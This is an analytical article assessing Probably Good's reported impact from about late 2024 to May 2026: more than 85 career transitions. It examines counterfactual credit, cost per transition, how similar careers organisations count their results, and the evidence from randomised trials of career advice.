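On 5 May 2026, Probably Good reported that it had helped more than 85 people move into impactful careers in the roughly 18 months since late 2024. It had also helped more than 190 people change their career plans. Over 380 people had taken some 1,100 positive steps, such as volunteering, donating, attending events and learning new skills. The figures come from an internal assessment, and Probably Good published only the highlights because it didn't have the capacity to prepare a longer version quickly.

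The totals cover the whole organisation, including its online guides and newsletter. Probably Good did not split them by service or by cause, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 85 had an advising call, found a job on the board, or went into AI safety or governance.

The three totals probably overlap, since most people who change jobs change their plans first. They also combine very different things. The 1,100 steps average about three per person, and going to an event is a much smaller step than learning a new skill. Probably Good did not say which careers it counted as "impactful", or whether it counted a short fellowship as a transition.

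No fuller version seems to have appeared since. Probably Good doesn't seem to have published an assessment of the earlier period either, although its growth figures depend on one.

### Growth from about five transitions

Probably Good described the 85 transitions as 17 times the number in its previous evaluation period, which implies about five in that period. With so small a base, a few more people would change the multiple a lot. If Probably Good had known of eight earlier transitions instead of five, the multiple would have been about 11.

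The two periods may also differ in length. Probably Good said the current one still had "a few months" to run, so it may last about two years, like the grant that paid for most of it. Probably Good did not give the length of the previous period. The monthly rate of transitions rose about elevenfold if that period lasted one year, or about 23-fold if it lasted two.

Some of the increase may come from better tracking, since asking people more often about jobs they found would bring in more reports even if the board led to no more hires. In the first five months of 2026, Probably Good repeatedly asked job board users to write in if they found a job there, and asked employers to do the same when they hired someone. In April it told users that these messages made "a huge difference" to its own and its funders' ability to know that the board was useful.

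Still, Probably Good almost certainly helped many more people than before, since it had far more money, a rebuilt advising service and a much larger job board. But the count of 85 is a better guide to what it achieved than the 17-fold increase.

### What would have happened anyway

Siobhan Ball, a reader of the announcement, asked how Probably Good separates the changes it caused from those people would have made anyway. Probably Good replied that it asks people how likely they would have been to make the change without its services, reads any notes they provide, and checks which services they used. It called this "very much a work in progress".

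It did not say whether 85 is the number before or after this adjustment. Since the announcement refers to 85 people, it is probably an unadjusted count of people who changed careers and had some help. If so, the number of transitions that would not have happened otherwise must be lower, by an amount that depends on people's answers. The table gives an invented example.

| People | Chance they would have made the move anyway | Transitions credited to the service |
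|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10% | 13.5 |
| 30 | 50% | 15 |
| 40 | 90% | 4 |
| **85** | | **32.5** |

In this example, Probably Good would deserve credit for about 32 transitions. If everyone had underestimated their chance of moving anyway by 20 percentage points, with the last group certain to have moved, the total would fall to 19.5. If all 85 people had instead put their chance at 10%, the total would be 76.

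Errors of that size are plausible. Few people can say accurately what they would have done without the help, especially a year later. People who received free, friendly help may also want to give it generous credit, particularly if they know that a good answer will help the service keep its funding. People who got a job they love are also probably more likely to reply than people whom the advice didn't help.

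Low response rates can also make the count too low. Some people who found excellent jobs through the board may never have written in, and with more than 150,000 clicks a year, there could easily be dozens of them. The count also leaves out people who had a call in early 2026 and will change jobs later. The number of people who used Probably Good and then moved into an impactful career could therefore be well above 85, even if far fewer than 85 moved because of it.

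One employer has publicly confirmed that a hire found it through Probably Good. Under the May announcement, Aidan Alexander thanked Probably Good for introducing FarmKind, which raises money for charities that help farmed animals, to its first hire, whom he called "excellent". This is better evidence than a click or an advisee's guess, because the employer knows who got the job. But it doesn't show whether that person would have heard of FarmKind some other way, or how good the next candidate was. It is also unclear whether Probably Good counted this hire among the 85.

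Coefficient Giving's *How Three Grantees Are Helping People Find High-Impact Careers* (2026) describes one case in more detail. Miri Muntean was a consultant when she found Probably Good's guide to non-profit entrepreneurship in late 2021. She says Probably Good's resources helped her decide to apply to Ambitious Impact's charity incubator, the Charity Entrepreneurship programme. After finishing it in 2024, she co-founded the Access to Medicines Initiative, which works to keep contraceptives in stock at public health facilities in Nigeria. The charity's work in one state is projected to save more than 100 lives over a year.

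If that projection is roughly right, Muntean's career change could matter more than dozens of ordinary ones, so a count of transitions can miss most of what is important. Credit is also hard to assign. Muntean had always expected to become an entrepreneur, so the guide may have brought her decision forward by some years, and the incubator then trained her and gave her a seed grant. Her decision also began with an online guide, not with the job board or advising, and more than two years passed before it led to a charity.

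### A rough cost per transition

Open Philanthropy's *Probably Good General Support 2024* (2024) announced a $2 million grant to Probably Good, meant to last two years. If Probably Good spent the money evenly, it spent about $1.5 million over 18 months, or roughly $17,600 for each of the 85 reported transitions.

This calculation leaves out any other income Probably Good had and counts only the 85 transitions as a benefit. Probably Good may have spent some of its $250,000 grant from May 2024 during the same period, and including all of it would raise the cost to about $20,600. But the calculation also leaves out the value of the 190 changed plans, any donations, and any help to people who read a guide and never got in touch. The founders had argued in 2020 that much of the project's value would be indirect.

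Public accounts give only limited information about the cost. Siviq, a website that presents data from American non-profits' tax filings, has the 2024 filing of the Probably Good Foundation, a legal entity formed that year. The foundation's unaudited accounts show a $1 million grant, presumably the first half of the $2 million, and no spending before it began operating in January 2025. If the new money paid for only the 16 months from January 2025 to the announcement, the total would be about $1.33 million, or about $15,700 per transition. The 2025 accounts would resolve much of the uncertainty, but they don't seem to be public yet.

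Uncertainty about counterfactual impact matters much more than uncertainty about spending. Spending of $1.5 million comes to about $46,000 per transition with the 32.5 transitions in the invented example, and about $77,000 with 19.5. Even at $77,000 each, the transitions could be excellent value if a few of these people do as much good as Muntean may have done, but they could be poor value if most of them moved between two fairly similar charities.

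The figure is also of little use in deciding whether to expand advising or the job board, because it is an average for the whole organisation. The two services probably have very different costs per transition, since each call takes an advisor's time, while one more visitor to the board adds almost no cost.

### The funder's judgement

In March 2025 the funder, then called Open Philanthropy, wrote that it had been "impressed" by the track record and potential of the three careers organisations it supported through its Effective Giving & Careers programme, including Probably Good. But in the same update it said it was too early to tell how the grants had gone. Its praise for their track record was therefore about work they had done before it funded them. If the implied figure is right, Probably Good's earlier record included only about five transitions in its last evaluation period, so the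 funder must have been relying partly on other evidence or on the organisation's potential.

A year later, Coefficient Giving still thought that careers work was harder to evaluate than the rest of its portfolio and that the effects of a career change could take years to become clear. But it said this work might be among its "highest-leverage" grantmaking. The article was about why the work is worth funding, and its examples were all successes.

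The same programme has a more developed method for judging grantees that raise money for charity. These grantees raised about $430 million in 2023 and 2024. After adjusting for the quality of the charities and for what donors would have given anyway, the funder credited them with about $160 million, or 37% of the total. A reduction of more than half would not be unusual in this kind of work, though there is no particular reason to expect the number of career transitions to shrink by the same proportion.

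Coefficient Giving has since reviewed its 2026 funding round for careers organisations. It had thought there was only a 25% chance of receiving more than 40 applications, but received almost 500. It expected grants making up about 85% of the funding it recommended to create some $5,500 of social benefit per dollar. That forecast covers a group of grants and is not evidence about Probably Good's results in particular. Many of the strongest proposals came from organisations well outside the EA network, so Probably Good may face more competition for money than it did in 2024.

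### How similar services count their results

For 2024, Animal Advocacy Careers reported eight known career changes from about 100 calls. At that rate, Probably Good's 500 calls would account for about 40 of the 85 transitions. This is only a guess, because the two services select different people and Probably Good may have spoken to some people more than once.

The *Animal Advocacy Careers 2024 Review* (2025) reported 26 transitions into animal advocacy roles across all the organisation's programmes. High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced people change careers, counted more than 50 transitions in 2025, mainly through a six-week group programme.

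| Organisation | Reported result | Period | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably Good | 85+ transitions | About 18 months to May 2026 | All services and causes |
| Animal Advocacy Careers | 8 known career changes | 2024 | Advising only, about 100 calls |
| Animal Advocacy Careers | 26 transitions | 2024 | All programmes, animal advocacy roles |
| High Impact Professionals | 50+ transitions | 2025 | All programmes, experienced professionals |

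Ranking the organisations on these figures would be a mistake. A senior manager's move may do more good than several by recent graduates, but the manager is also more likely to have been able to make it without help. Animal Advocacy Careers can more easily track who gets hired because it works in one field, while Probably Good advises on many and is less likely to hear about a job at, say, a ministry of health.

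Costs are also hard to compare. High Impact Professionals estimated that it had $2.5 million of counterfactual impact in 2025, 16.2 times its costs. If the multiplier is simply impact divided by cost, it spent about $154,000, or roughly $3,000 per transition, compared with Probably Good's $17,600. But High Impact Professionals had the equivalent of only 1.6 full-time staff and relied on a large network of volunteer facilitators and mentors, whose time isn't included in the cost. Its $2.5 million estimate also covers donation pledges, not just careers.

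High Impact Professionals also removed a few transitions that it had counted in earlier years but never happened. Probably Good has not said whether it checks for this. A running total that only goes up will include anyone who accepts an offer and then withdraws, or who leaves after three months.

Animal Advocacy Careers has tried to combine importance and counterfactual impact in one number. One unit is roughly the value of causing a top candidate to "materialize out of nowhere" and take an average job at an effective animal charity, according to Animal Charity Evaluators' *Animal Advocacy Careers Program Achievements* (2022). Animal Advocacy Careers interviewed people who had taken its online course and later found such jobs, and estimated the course's total at five units. The measure is still subjective, but it gives less credit for someone who was about to get the job anyway and more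 for someone employers badly need. A similar measure from Probably Good would be far more useful than a count of transitions, though comparing jobs across many causes would be difficult.

*Charity Evaluation*, a fairly detailed outside review of Animal Advocacy Careers' programmes, found that evidence supported most of the organisation's account of how it helps animals. There seems to be no comparable outside review of Probably Good.

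### Evidence from controlled trials

In a randomised trial, researchers offer a service to some applicants at random, refuse the rest, and compare what happens to both groups, so nobody has to imagine what they would have done without the service. The trial closest to Probably Good's advising is in Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions*. Animal Advocacy Careers randomly invited 68 of the 134 people who applied for a call of about an hour and turned the others away. Six months after they applied, it surveyed both groups about their plans, behaviour and attitudes.

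The people who had been offered a call did better on several measures, and Animal Advocacy Careers treated the results as tentative evidence of a benefit. But the difference in career plans was not statistically significant. More people in the control group than in the invited group failed to complete the second survey, so the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with other methods, it found effects of similar size, but none were statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers also looked up participants' jobs on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied. These results didn't depend on who answered the survey, and Animal Advocacy Careers found them promising too, but it thought most people had probably not had time to act on new plans.

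A trial in Edinburgh is closer to what a job board does. Belot, Kircher and Muller (2019), in *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost*, invited 300 unemployed people to search for real jobs on the researchers' website once a week for 12 weeks. After three weeks, they offered half of them, chosen at random, a version that suggested related occupations and showed vacancies in them. This group considered a wider range of jobs and got 44% more interviews, with most of the gain among people who had been searching narrowly. The base was only 0.09 interviews a week, according to What Works Growth's *How to evaluate employment training*, so the gain amounts to about one extra interview per person every 25 weeks. The researchers found no sign that more people got jobs, although the study was too small to rule it out. For Probably Good, this means that even a real increase in interviews, which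 are much closer to a job than clicks are, does not necessarily mean that more people are hired.

In the 2020 discussion of Probably Good's launch, someone asked Sella Nevo how he would measure whether the organisation led more people into the highest-priority careers. The founders planned to start with changes in people's values, beliefs and plans, and to rely heavily on qualitative methods. Later they hoped to compare the careers of people who discovered 80,000 Hours through Probably Good with those of people who found it elsewhere. A reader then proposed a trial randomly assigning some applicants to Probably Good or 80,000 Hours. Another liked the idea but pointed out that many applicants would look at both, that the two organisations wanted different outcomes, and that the trial would need a very large sample.

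The worry about sample size is justified. If 8% of advised people changed careers, compared with 4% of similar people who were turned away, a trial would need about 550 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Probably Good's advisors took about a year to hold 500 calls.

Probably Good does not seem to have run such a trial. The fairest time to run one would be when it has more suitable applicants than its advisors can meet. It could then choose among them by lottery and look up everyone's jobs two years later. In April 2025 its advisors could still take more people, so a lottery then would have meant turning away people they could have helped.
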